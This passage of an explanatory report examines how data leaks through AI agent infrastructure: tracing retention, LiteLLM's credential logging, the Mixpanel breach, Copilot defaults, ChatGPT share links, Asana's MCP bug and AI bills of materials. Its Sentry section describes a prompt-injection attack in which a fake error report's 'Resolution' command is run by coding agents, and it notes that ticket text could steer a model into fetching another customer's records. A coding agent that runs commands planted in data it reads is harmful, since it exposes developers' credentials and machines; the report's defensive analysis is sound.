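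Ordinary disk encryption does not reduce search quality but, as in the Vercel case, it protects data only from someone who steals a disk or backup, not from someone who can query the database.

### Keeping customers apart

A company that hosts vector databases can give each customer a separate database, or store many customers' records in one and label each record with its owner. Separate databases cost more to run but limit the damage from a mistake. With labels, every search must filter by owner, and one query without the filter can return another customer's passages. An attacker who gets past the login, as on the Milvus management port, may reach every customer's records.

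Filters can also affect search quality. Suppose the database finds the ten closest passages and then removes those the user isn't allowed to see. If eight belong to other people, the agent gets only two, even though the user's records may contain other relevant passages that ranked below the top ten. Applying the filter during the search avoids this but requires more computation.

The furniture shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its agent uses one API key for every customer, so the database cannot identify which customer a search is for. The application has to add the customer's identity to each search. It should take that identity from the login rather than from the model, because hidden instructions in a message could lead the model to supply another customer's identity and retrieve that customer's records.

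However, strict filtering would remove much of what makes the old tickets useful. The shop stored them so that the agent could see how staff had handled similar complaints, and nearly all of those came from other customers. The shop could instead remove names, order numbers and health details before embedding the tickets, which would also leave less for a thief to recover. The agent would still find earlier cases of double charging, but it might no longer find the one in which staff rushed a refund because the customer was going into hospital.

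## Tracing and analytics vendors: LiteLLM, Mixpanel and Sentry

The furniture shop's application still sends every new ticket in full to the tracing service, even if the shop removes health details from its old tickets before embedding them. Companies use tracing, analytics and error-tracking vendors to see how their software behaves. These vendors are easy to overlook because the agent would work without them. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data about its API customers from a web analytics company. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its gateway could copy credentials into traces, and in June researchers showed that outsiders could plant instructions for coding agents in an error tracker.

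### What a trace records

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a database lookup, with a start time, an end time and named fields. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for these records, has published conventions for naming the fields that describe AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every model call to record the type of operation and the provider, and recommends recording settings and token counts. Developers can also add the full messages, the system instructions and the definitions of the available tools.

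Developers often want the full text because an agent can fail without causing an error. Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund that the customer is owed. Every model call and lookup succeeded, so the timings and token counts look normal. An engineer has to read the text to find out whether the search returned an old policy, the connector left out the second charge, or the model received the correct information and ignored it. Teams also reuse recorded conversations to test a new prompt before releasing it.

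The messages field holds the whole chat history sent to the model, including earlier tool calls and their results. The shop's application resends the conversation with each model call, so one trace with full content can hold four copies of the customer's ticket and two of her payment history, plus any copy in the lookup's span. A filter that cleans only that span would miss the other copies.

### One step, raw and masked

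The table shows part of the span for the last model call, in which the model writes its reply. The field names are OpenTelemetry's and the contents are invented. The masked version comes from software that looks for order numbers, card digits and email addresses.

| Field | Raw | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | chat |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv_7731 | conv_7731 |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 5480 | 5480 |
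| `gen_ai.input.messages` (the ticket) | You charged my card twice for order 48213. I need the money back before I go into hospital next week. Write to dana@example.com. | You charged my card twice for order ORDER_1. I need the money back before I go into hospital next week. Write to EMAIL_1. |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` (the lookup result) | Order 48213: two charges of $640, card ending 4417 | Order ORDER_1: two charges of $640, card ending CARD_1 |
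| `gen_ai.output.messages` | We charged you twice for order 48213 and will refund $640. | We charged you twice for order ORDER_1 and will refund $640. |

The software uses the same label wherever the order number appears, so an engineer can still check that the agent looked up the right order. But the most sensitive detail, the hospital stay, remains because it has no fixed format for a rule to match. The shop could use a language model to find such remarks, but that would add another component that reads every ticket.

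### Capture and retention defaults

OpenTelemetry's defaults would produce only the first three rows of the table. The fields for messages and instructions are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A separate event that can carry the same text is also opt-in, according to TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway. However, the conventions are still in development, and existing tracing libraries are supposed to keep their older behaviour unless the user switches, so an engineer has to check what the installed library sends.

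LangChain, which runs the tracing service LangSmith, says its integrations for common frameworks capture inputs and outputs without manual code changes. An engineer who connects one to get timings may also start sending customers' messages to LangSmith.

OpenTelemetry standardises the records but does not store them, so retention depends on the product that receives them.

| Product | Default retention | What can lengthen it |
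|---|---|---|
| LangSmith, hosted | 14 days on the base tier | Automated scoring or rules can extend it to as much as 180 days |
| Langfuse | No automatic deletion until the customer sets a period of at least 3 days | Not applicable |
| Datadog's application tracing | 15 or 30 days for indexed spans, depending on the plan | Datadog keeps viewed traces for as long as the account exists |

LangSmith's 14-day base-tier retention period may not apply to the tickets that matter most. According to LangChain's *Data retention*, new evaluators extend retention by default. If the shop sets up an automatic evaluator to score conversations with upset customers and doesn't opt out of the extension, a trace from 1 December 2026 could last until 30 May 2027 instead of 15 December 2026. A rule that matches one step extends retention for the whole trace, and a rule for conversation threads extends it for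 every trace in the thread. LangChain explains that such traces are more interesting, which may be true, but they are also likely to contain the most personal detail.

The 180-day maximum took effect on 14 September 2026 and applies only to new traces. A trace stored the day before under the earlier 400-day limit would remain until October 2027. If an engineer copies a trace's inputs and outputs into a LangSmith dataset for testing, the copy has no deletion date.

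Looking at a trace can have the same effect at Datadog. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists viewed traces as retained "for the duration of the account", so an engineer who opens a trace to investigate a complaint may cause Datadog to keep it for years. Langfuse's *Data Retention* also describes a data access window for each hosted plan, such as 30 days on the Hobby plan, but this window is not a deletion date.

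### LiteLLM's logging fault

On 18 March 2026, six days before attackers published malicious versions of its package, LiteLLM disclosed that its gateway could write credentials into logs and traces. The fault involved guardrails, which are checks that a gateway runs on requests or answers, for example to block abusive messages, and which customers can write themselves.

Some custom guardrails returned the entire request object, though a guardrail needs to return only a short result, such as whether the request may proceed. LiteLLM keeps the request's headers in that object while it handles a call, and the Authorization header contains the caller's credential in plain text. LiteLLM logged the returned object with the headers included.

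LiteLLM says administrators with access to spending data could see the credentials in the gateway's spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's tracing system could see them in traces. Other monitoring tools that received the guardrail's output could get them too. In the furniture shop's case, the header would probably contain an application's internal key for the gateway, because the gateway adds the provider's key later. A support analyst who could read traces could then send model requests as that application.

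A bug caused the leak, and LiteLLM reported no attacker. The leak required a particular kind of custom guardrail, so most users may have been unaffected, but LiteLLM said it did not know how long the leak had lasted. It told users to upgrade to version 1.82.3 or later and replace any credentials that might have been exposed.

LiteLLM had made similar mistakes before. Aikido (2024) recorded a fault that put raw requests, including authorisation headers, into spending logs. In another version, according to an entry published by Intruder, LiteLLM's masking code hid only the first five characters of each API key, so 45 characters of a 50-character key would remain in the log.

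The tracing vendor Braintrust found a related bug in its own software for recording LiteLLM calls. If a developer passed a provider's key directly in the call, the software could store it in the trace. Keys that LiteLLM read from environment variables were not affected. The fixed version records only parameters on a list of safe ones. This is sounder than removing known secrets, because LiteLLM accepts arbitrary parameters and nobody can list every name a developer might give a password. Upgrading does not remove keys from traces that Braintrust has already stored, so affected customers still have to identify and replace the exposed keys.

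### Mixpanel and OpenAI's account data

OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyze activity on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Jungco (2025), in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*, reports that the attack began with a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI published a notice the next day.

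OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) separates what the attacker may have taken from what stayed safe.

| Possibly exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|
| Account holder's name and email address | Chats, API requests and API usage data |
| Approximate location (city, state and country) | Passwords and API keys |
| Browser and operating system | Session and authentication tokens |
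| Referring websites | Payment details |
| Organisation or user IDs | Government IDs |

OpenAI first described those affected as API users. On 19 December, it added that a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website were also affected, and that it had already notified them with the others. The notice does not give the total number of affected users.

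OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, stopped using the company altogether and began wider security reviews of its vendors. It did not tell customers to change passwords or keys, which was reasonable given what the attacker took. The main risk was phishing. Someone who knew the name, email address and organisation ID of the shop's engineer could write a convincing warning about the shop's OpenAI account and ask for the API key.

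Even zero data retention at OpenAI would not have prevented this, because Mixpanel received data about people using a website, not prompts or answers. The shop had no contract with Mixpanel and could have learned of it only from OpenAI. A similar breach at a tracing vendor could be much more serious, because a thief who exported the shop's traces would get the tickets themselves.

### Sentry and instructions in error reports

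Data can also travel from a monitoring service to an agent. Developers use Sentry to collect reports of errors in their software, and many now ask a coding agent to read the reports and fix the cause. Websites send errors to Sentry directly from visitors' browsers, so each site's public code contains a key called a Data Source Name (DSN). Anyone who copies the key can submit false reports, but can't use it to read existing ones.

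Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker could use Sentry to run code on a developer's computer. The attacker copies the Sentry key from a website and uses it to send Sentry an invented error. The error text includes a section headed "Resolution", formatted to look like Sentry's own advice, with a command to run. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, takes the command for a genuine fix and runs it with the developer's permissions.

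In the tests, the command downloaded a package that the researchers controlled. A malicious package could have taken AWS keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets from the developer's machine. The attack uses only connections that the developer's company has authorised, and it doesn't require breaking into Sentry or the company. Tenet says ordinary security software would therefore miss it. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

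Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose public keys would accept such reports, and says agents at more than 100 organisations ran its test code. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, without specifying whether this is a share of attempts, organisations or something else. The rate should not be applied to the 2,388 organisations, because an exposed key allows this attack only if someone also lets an agent read the reports and run commands. The confirmed cases at more than 100 organisations are better evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory.

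Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop them. Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it, declined to fix the underlying cause because that was "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific piece of text. Hackread's *Agentjacking* attributes this account of Sentry's response to Tenet.

Sentry has a point, because browsers must be able to report errors without a secret, and Sentry cannot easily tell a real crash from an invented one. But a filter for one phrase stops only attackers who use that phrase. Developers can do more by running the agent in a sandbox without valuable credentials, or by requiring approval for each command. Approval works only if the developer reads the command and doubts it, and the false report is designed to make the command look routine.

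The same attack could come through the shop's own traces, and the attacker wouldn't need a Sentry key. A customer can write anything in a ticket, and the application copies the ticket into a trace. If an engineer then asks a coding agent to read the failed traces and repair the application, the agent also reads the customer's text.

### Logs that a company has to keep

Deleting traces sooner limits what a thief can take, but it can also leave investigators without evidence. In the Drift case, attackers began exporting Salesforce data on 8 August 2025, and Google published its report on 26 August. By then, a company that kept its own records for only 14 days would have lost those from the first four days of the theft. The NSA's advice to log every MCP tool call with its exact parameters helps investigators, but those parameters may include details that a privacy officer wants removed.

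Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, as LangChain notes in its guidance on retention. But the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The original start date for most such systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its system.

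The furniture shop's support agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that screens job applicants generally would be. If an employer relied on hosted LangSmith traces for its logs, even the 180-day maximum would fall slightly short of six calendar months, which last at least 181 days. The employer would have to export the logs before LangSmith deleted them.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping the full text for a short time, so that engineers can find faults, and a separate record without the conversation for longer. The separate record would hold the time, the tool, the account and an internal order number. When someone reports an incident, the company can suspend deletion of any remaining full text. Investigators would be able to use the separate record to identify which customers' data had been accessed with a stolen token. It would be less useful after a prompt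 injection, because they would need the hidden instructions and might discover the attack only after the full text had been deleted.

### Reducing what a trace exposes

#### Masking before export

Masking protects data from the vendor only if the shop's application does it before sending the trace, because a vendor that masks text on arrival has already received the original. The application can limit structured fields to an approved list, as Braintrust now does. Free text needs pattern rules, which will catch most card numbers but miss personal details such as the hospital stay. For tickets on sensitive subjects, it is safer to leave out the message.

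Masking code can also fail in ways unrelated to privacy. In September 2026, a customer's LiteLLM servers repeatedly ran out of memory after a developer routed records of failed model calls through an existing function for masking credentials. According to LiteLLM, the way the function copied the records roughly doubled their size with each retry. The outage also required a failing model provider and an unreachable database, which is a reason to test masking code under those conditions.

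#### Sampling

The shop could send the vendor only a sample of its traces. With 1,000 requests a day and a 5% sample, the vendor would receive 50 traces a day, and most customers' messages would never leave the shop's systems. Sampling does little to protect credentials, though. If a fault puts the same key into every trace, a thief could get it from any one of those 50.

A random sample would also usually miss the one conversation a customer complains about. The shop could instead decide after each run whether to keep its trace, and always keep the failures. But the software would have to hold the whole trace until the run ends and then recognise a failure, which is difficult because some failures look like successes, as the wrongly refused refund did.

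#### Self-hosting

If the shop ran the tracing software on its own servers, it would no longer need an outside vendor, but it would still be storing traces. Self-hosted Langfuse keeps data indefinitely by default, so a shop that switched for privacy could end up keeping traces longer unless someone set a limit. LangChain lets the administrator of a self-hosted LangSmith choose which extended retention periods are available. Even with self-hosting, LiteLLM's fault would still have exposed keys to staff who could read traces. The shop's engineers would also have to install security updates and keep the server off the public internet.

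#### Short retention

A short retention period deletes whole traces, so it also removes sensitive remarks that masking misses. But with Langfuse's three-day minimum, an engineer returning from a week's holiday might find that the trace behind a complaint had been deleted. Fourteen days is probably better for the shop, provided that its engineers turn off automatic extensions and don't copy unmasked tickets into test datasets. A leaked key still works after the trace that exposed it is deleted.

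## Convenience features that move data: Copilot, ChatGPT links and Asana

Even if a company masks its traces and vets its connectors, its data can end up somewhere new because a vendor turned on a feature or an employee ticked a box. The following three cases did not involve an attacker. In January 2026, Microsoft began turning on Anthropic's Claude models by default for most business customers of Copilot, its AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office software. In July 2025, OpenAI removed an option that had put shared ChatGPT conversations into Google's search results. In June 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, shut down its MCP server because a bug could show one customer's data to another.

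### Claude in Microsoft Copilot

Copilot drafts documents and answers questions using a company's files and messages. In September 2025, Microsoft began letting customers choose Claude as well as OpenAI's models for some Copilot features. An administrator had to opt in, and Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement then governed the customer's use of Claude.

*Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) criticised this early version as apparently rushed. One complaint was that Microsoft recorded too little about when Researcher, a Copilot agent, had used Anthropic's models. An administrator might have struggled to find out which requests had gone to Anthropic.

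#### A new sub-processor under an existing contract

In December 2025, Microsoft announced that Anthropic would become one of its sub-processors. Microsoft says that its own product terms and data protection addendum now apply to Claude in Copilot, and that Anthropic works under Microsoft's oversight. Customers had already signed Microsoft's contract, so they did not have to accept new terms.

This gave customers some legal protection, because they no longer had to rely on separate terms with Anthropic. But the old opt-in had required someone at the customer's company to decide whether to send its data to Anthropic. Under the new arrangement, most customers could start sending data without anyone at the company making that decision.

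The new setting appeared in Microsoft's admin centre on 8 December 2025 and took effect on 7 January 2026, so administrators had 30 days, including the Christmas holidays, to turn it off. Microsoft also publishes a list of its sub-processors and lets customers subscribe to notifications of changes. If nobody at the furniture shop saw the setting or a notification, its staff might first have learned of the change from the label Copilot shows when Claude is in use.

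Some customers had longer, because Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by the end of February. itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, records a further delay for Researcher.

Microsoft left Claude off by default in the UK, the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Microsoft said this was because Claude was outside its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Claude was also excluded from Microsoft's promises to process some customers' data in their own country.

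Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, warned that Copilot would send data to Anthropic's data centres, mostly at Amazon and Google, which could be a problem for companies with regulatory or data-residency requirements. American companies with such requirements had to turn Claude off themselves.

European customers who had accepted Anthropic's terms in 2025 had to opt in again under the new arrangement. Microsoft could therefore ask customers to decide again, and chose to do so only in some regions.

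#### How the European default changed

| From | Setting | EU and EFTA | UK | Most other business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude in some features, under Anthropic's terms | Off | Off | Off |
| 7 January 2026 | Claude across Copilot, under Microsoft's terms | Off | Off | On |
| 4 May 2026 | Claude in Excel and PowerPoint only | On for new customers and some existing ones | On for new customers, varied for existing ones | Covered by the general setting |
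| 9 December 2026 | Claude across Copilot | On unless an administrator has disabled it | On unless an administrator has disabled it | Already on |

The May change was easy to miss because, according to Microsoft, Excel and PowerPoint have their own setting, apart from the general Copilot one. Microsoft says the Excel and PowerPoint setting was on by default for European and British customers who joined after 25 March 2026. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, another copied notice, told existing customers that if they kept the default, processing would take place outside the EU Data Boundary from 4 May. An administrator in the EU could therefore have checked the general setting and seen that Claude was off, while Copilot in Excel was sending data outside the boundary.

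On 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude would be off by default for editing Word documents in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

On 5 November, Microsoft's head of Copilot promised to bring Claude inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year, in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026). The post also described the setting as disabled by default in the EU and EFTA. This was true of the general setting, but the Excel and PowerPoint setting was on for many customers. On 14 November, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reported that Microsoft would turn on the general setting on 9 December.

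Microsoft will leave Claude off where an administrator has explicitly disabled it, but will enable it for all users where nobody has changed the setting. If an administrator opened the page in March, saw that Claude was off and changed nothing, Microsoft will still enable it.

Microsoft is retiring the option that limits Claude to its office apps. Customers with that setting will move to "All users", the broadest setting, on 9 December unless they choose another first, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026).

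The default might also change before the processing moves. Microsoft plans to start moving the processing in early December, but Lamanna committed only to the end of the year. A European customer that needs its data to stay within the boundary should confirm that the move is complete before allowing Claude.

The move also determines only where Microsoft processes the data. Anthropic would still be an additional vendor, so a law firm that had promised its clients a fixed list of vendors would have to turn Claude off or update the list.

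The new default also applies to British customers, but Anthropic still processes their data in the United States, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*. She cites The Register's explanation that Microsoft can change the default because the EU Data Boundary does not cover the UK. But the UK was also outside the boundary in January, when Microsoft left Claude off there.

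Models such as Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic requires data retention, stay off after the December change unless an administrator opts in separately. Topedia Blog quotes Microsoft's warning that its customer agreement does not protect the data Anthropic stores for these models.

### ChatGPT's discoverable links

ChatGPT users could share a conversation by creating a link to it. For a time in 2025, OpenAI offered a checkbox that let search engines list the conversation. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called this feature a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025).

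The option was off by default. A user had to choose a conversation to share and then tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature*, smaller text underneath explained that this "allows it to be shown in web searches".

Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google searches, The Washington Times (2025) reported. They included evaluations of job applicants, accounts of mental health problems, confessions to crimes and companies' private software code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*.

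The 4,500 is a count of search results, not of people who published a conversation by mistake. Some people presumably wanted readers, which was the purpose of the feature. A single search could also have missed conversations that Google had listed. Still, few people would knowingly publish a confession to a crime, so a good number probably misunderstood the box.

OpenAI at first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", according to a news report quoted in a mailing-list exchange (David, 2025, *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*). Anyone who read both lines had the facts, but someone about to send a link to a colleague could easily take "discoverable" to mean that the colleague could find the chat, and the mention of web searches was in the smaller text. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison,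 2025) treats the episode as a lesson in how hard such choices are to present.

OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that this followed a growing number of privacy complaints. Stuckey said the option had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". The Washington Times reported that users could no longer share chats at all, but Stuckey's statement covers only the search option. Removing the option could not delete copies that readers had already saved.

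Even with a clearer label, the person who ticks the box can consent only to sharing their own words, and a conversation may contain information about other people. A manager who pasted in an applicant's CV and asked for an assessment could publish the conversation without the applicant or the employer knowing.

An employee at the furniture shop could have pasted the customer's ticket into ChatGPT for help with a reply, then shared the conversation with a colleague and ticked the box. The customer's hospital stay could then have appeared in Google, although she had never used ChatGPT and the employee had no right to publish it.

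### Asana's MCP server

Asana launched its MCP server on 1 May 2025. Customers who opted in could connect an AI assistant to Asana and ask it about their projects and tasks.

The server did not fully check which customer's data a user was allowed to see. SANS explains that users could get the types of data they could normally access, but from other customers' accounts. If an employee at the furniture shop had asked an assistant for open tasks about refunds, the answer might have included another company's tasks.

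Asana found the bug on 4 June. UpGuard (2025) thinks the bug was probably in the first release, in which case it lasted 34 days. Asana took the server offline and fixed the code, but did not notify customers until 16 June. It said the incident did not result from a hack, and there was no sign that anyone had viewed another customer's data.

In the meantime, Asana described the shutdown on 5 June as maintenance on its public status page and first mentioned a bug there on 16 June, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Two months later, Salesloft similarly did not mention stolen tokens when it asked customers to reconnect Drift. Customers of both companies lost days in which they could have checked their own records.

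Asana said the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. That is less than 1% of its more than 130,000 paying customers. UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server. The 1,000 therefore probably includes every customer that had used the server, and the number whose data reached someone else could be much lower.

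An employee who connected an assistant to Asana, like the person who ticked ChatGPT's box, was deciding about other people's data as well as their own. Asana told customers that the bug could have exposed information from their organisation's account that the connected user could see, so one project manager with wide access could have put many colleagues' work at risk.

Asana restored the server on 17 June. The company had reset every connection, so customers stayed disconnected until they chose to reconnect manually. It also offered them logs of their users' activity and asked them to delete any data belonging to someone else.

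That data could be difficult to delete because the assistant's answer might remain in a chat history, and the model provider and a tracing service might each have kept a copy. SANS advises customers to review AI-generated summaries as well as logs. But an assistant may combine tasks from several projects in one paragraph, and a reader may not notice that one task came from another company.

### The case for turning features on by default

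Microsoft defends the Copilot change mainly as a matter of choice. Lamanna argues that the best model for a task can change, and that Copilot lets employees use several models under the same security and administrative controls. Some Copilot features work only when Anthropic's models are enabled, so if Claude were off by default, employees at companies where nobody checks the settings would never get them.

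This is a good argument for offering Claude, but a weaker one for enabling it without asking. With Claude on by default, employees can choose between models, but Microsoft has decided for their employer which companies may process the employer's data. Microsoft could have kept Claude off and asked each administrator to decide, as it did in Europe in January.

If the default is wrong for a company, it is also easier to correct when Claude is off than when it is on. An administrator can turn Claude on in a few minutes, but turning it off stops further requests without undoing the processing that has already happened. A default that sends data to a new company or country therefore needs a stronger justification than one that adds a new button.

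Microsoft's contract provides part of that justification: its data protection terms apply to Claude, and Microsoft promises not to use customers' data to train foundation models. The justification becomes much stronger for EU customers once processing moves inside the boundary. It is weakest in the UK, where Microsoft is changing the default while data still goes to the United States.

There is also a security argument for broad access, because employees without an approved tool may turn to personal accounts. Tech.co cites a report by Gusto, a payroll company, in which 45% of staff said they had used AI tools without consulting their boss. The problem is therefore common, but adding Claude to Copilot would not necessarily reduce it, because employees already had an approved tool in Copilot with OpenAI's models.

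Asana's bug is some evidence for making new features opt-in rather than on by default. Because its MCP server was opt-in, the bug affected only about 1,000 customers. It might have exposed many more if Asana had connected all its customers automatically. New features are likely to have undiscovered bugs, and an opt-in period limits how many customers those bugs can affect.

ChatGPT's checkbox was also opt-in, but people still published things by accident. Leaving a feature off by default protects only people who understand what they are turning on. Vercel's sensitive setting for environment variables added protection, so having it off by default was the problem. The safer default, on or off, is the one that exposes less data.

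### What an administrator can lock

| Feature | What an administrator can decide for everyone | What each user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Copilot | Whether to allow all users, no users, or specific users and groups | Whether to use Claude, in features that offer a choice |
| Claude in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents | The same, with additional controls in a separate admin centre | Which permitted model an agent uses |
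| ChatGPT's search option, on a personal account | Nothing | Whether to share a chat and tick the box, until OpenAI removed it |
| Asana's MCP server, on Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans | Which AI apps may connect | Whether to connect a permitted app |
| Asana's MCP server, on other plans | Whether to ask Asana to block the older beta app | Whether to connect other apps |

Microsoft gives administrators the most control. If an administrator blocks Claude, employees cannot turn it back on. If the furniture shop wants to keep Claude out of Copilot, its administrator should select "No users" before 9 December, even if Claude already appears to be off. The administrator can still block Claude after that date, but by then employees may have used it with company files.

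The setting may not cover everything Microsoft does with AI sub-processors. Microsoft says it may also use them to help build product features and troubleshoot problems, and refers customers to its published list to see which companies are involved. A customer concerned about those uses has to check both the setting and the list.

Asana lets administrators on its Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans allow or block individual AI apps. According to its documentation, customers on other plans can only ask the support team, and only about the beta version of the connector, which Asana scheduled for shutdown in 2026. On those plans, each employee with an Asana account may be able to decide whether to connect an assistant.

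Employers have the least control over personal accounts. The furniture shop could forbid staff to paste customers' tickets into ChatGPT, but it could not have switched off the search option in an employee's own account or seen who had ticked it. It could more easily give staff an approved assistant and a way to share its answers inside the company, to remove the reason for using a personal account.

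## Bills of materials for AI systems

An administrator can block a feature or revoke a key only after learning that the company depends on it. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software or an AI system. Companies have used these lists for ordinary software for years, and governments and standards bodies now want to extend them to AI. The formats can already describe most of the furniture shop's agent stack, but the tools that generate the lists leave large gaps, and some parts of an agent can change within a day of being listed.

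### What a software bill of materials is for

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with 17 partner bodies, calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and hash. The SBOM should also show which other components each one depends on, including indirect dependencies.

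The main use of a software bill of materials (SBOM) is to find every affected system when a component turns out to be bad. For example, a company that made a new SBOM for every build could have searched them all on 24 March 2026 for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, including copies installed through another package. Without SBOMs, its engineers would have had to inspect each server. CISA says SBOMs make the response significantly faster but gives no figures.

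CISA also wants a company to be able to rule out a newly reported flaw if the flawed component is not on the list. This is safe only if the list is complete. A company can still use an incomplete list to spot flawed components that are on it, but may wrongly conclude that it is unaffected if one was left out. CISA therefore asks authors to mark details they don't know, and to distinguish these from details they are withholding.

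### What the AI extensions add

The two widely used formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which began at OWASP.

SPDX 3 groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile records a model's type, field of application, limitations and energy use, as well as how the software uses the model and which industry standards it meets. The Dataset profile covers the data behind a model, including how it was collected and whether it contains sensitive personal information.

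CycloneDX added AI models in version 1.5, in June 2023. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7, which has machine-learning entries for models and datasets. These include model cards, standard summaries of what a model is for and where it falls short. CycloneDX also has service entries describing outside APIs that the software may call.

The service entries are more useful to the furniture shop than the machine-learning ones, although they are not specific to AI. The shop rents its model, so only the provider could fill in most of the training details. The breaches at LiteLLM, Drift, Context.ai and Mixpanel involved packages, tokens and vendors, and none involved a model's weights or training data.

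### An entry for the shop's connector

In CycloneDX, the shop could describe the remote connector that looks up payment histories like this:

```json
{
  "bom-ref": "payment-connector",
  "provider": { "name": "Example Connector Company" },
  "name": "Payment history MCP server",
  "endpoints": ["mcp.connector.example/payments"],
  "authenticated": true,
  "x-trust-boundary": true,
  "data": [
    { "classification": "customer personal data", "flow": "inbound" },
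    { "classification": "payment records", "flow": "outbound" }
  ]
}
```

The two lines after the endpoint show that the server requires a login and that calling it sends data across a trust boundary, here from the shop to another company. The classifications are the shop's own labels. The direction is relative to the service, as HexDocs' *API Reference* explains, so "inbound" means data entering the connector, such as the order number, and "outbound" means the payment records it returns.

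The larger vendor that runs the customer database needs its own entry, and the shop can record that the connector depends on that vendor. If the vendor announced a breach, the shop could search for its name and find both the connector and the agent.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only one field in a service entry, the name. It also provides no way to enforce accuracy or completeness, so passing a format check is weak evidence that a bill of materials is reliable.

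#### Retention and credential scope

The service entry in CycloneDX 1.7 has no dedicated field for how long the service keeps data or what its credentials allow. The line `"authenticated": true` would be the same for a token that can read one customer's payments and for one that can delete the whole database.

The shop could add both facts as custom properties, which are free-form name-value pairs. For example, it could invent a property called `shop:retention` with the value "90 days". Its own engineers could search for that, but another company's software could not interpret the name. Custom properties are therefore reasonable for use inside one company but poorly suited to comparing vendors.

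SPDX may not close the gap either. In January 2026, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1, with a new profile for services, and warned that features could change before the final version. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the profile covers a catalogue of services, subscription terms, deployment settings, usage and security monitoring. Bennet mentions neither retention nor credential scope, though retention could perhaps go under subscription terms.

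CycloneDX 2.0 looks more promising because it would have a place for retention periods and permissions. It introduces data profiles, which list the obligations attached to data from collection to disposal, and records of which tools an agent may call and where a person must approve. CycloneDX planned to release it in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

Researchers have also proposed additions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) presents an Agent Bill of Materials whose sample entry for an MCP server includes a permissions field. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes also listing a server's tool names, descriptions, parameters and approval steps, because these directly affect what the agent does. If the shop had saved the descriptions, it could have noticed a switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, where a malicious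 tool description replaced a harmless one.

### Minimum elements from the G7 and CISA

The G7's cybersecurity agencies set out a shared concept of an SBOM for AI in June 2025. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for one, in seven groups: the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

The system-level elements are the most relevant to an agent stack. One covers data flow, including outside services' APIs and the protocols that agents use to communicate. Another covers data usage, and the suggested entry is a link to technical documentation, which may describe what an API logs. A company could therefore follow the guidance and still have the retention periods documented only on a vendor's web page, where programs can't search for them reliably.

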